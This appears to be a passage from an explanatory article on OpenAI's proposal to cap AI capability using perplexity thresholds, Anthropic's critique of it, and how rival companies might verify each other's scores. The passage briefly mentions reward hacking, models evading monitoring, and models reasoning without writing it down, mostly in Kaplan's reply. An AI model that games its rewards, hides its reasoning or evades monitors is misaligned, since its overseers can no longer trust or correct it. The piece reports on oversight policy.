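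He wanted developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they could better understand and monitor their models. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made this a company proposal. They argued that even a well-behaved system could escape human control if it far exceeded human understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes two principles: how far AI may exceed people should be subject to limits that can change over time, and developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. So even with the Forum and weeks of direct talks, OpenAI lacked the information that Askell and colleagues consider essential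 for trust.

Perplexity is awkward to compare between companies. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, with a logarithm of −80. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, they score 0.8 and 1.0 per token, although they predicted it equally well. Dividing by the number of letters instead would solve this, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

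Anthropic's reply came on 4 December from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who published the equivalent curves for Claude. A Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his main figures. He compared OpenAI's scores with an index of general ability that Anthropic uses internally:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
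| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Perplexity reflects what a model gains from the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text, but not what it gains later from reinforcement learning. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet had almost the same perplexity, while their ability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

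Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that limiting only the first stage would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can lead to reward hacking if the rewards are badly designed. He preferred combining ability tests, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside companies. He also suggested that companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor.

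The two positions overlap. Pachocki had conceded that perplexity misses gains from reasoning, and OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Kaplan accepted that stronger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which is part of why OpenAI wants limits. Both men also gave competitors useful information. For instance, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

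Companies that shared a limit would need some way to check each other's scores. OpenAI calculated its scores on private code, so Anthropic can't repeat the calculation, and a company near the limit would have a reason to report a worse score than its model deserved. METR has agreements with both companies and could in principle run the same secret test at each, without showing either company the other's model. But if the companies then agreed to stop at a certain score, they would be jointly withholding products, which Amodei had wanted a waiver to discuss.
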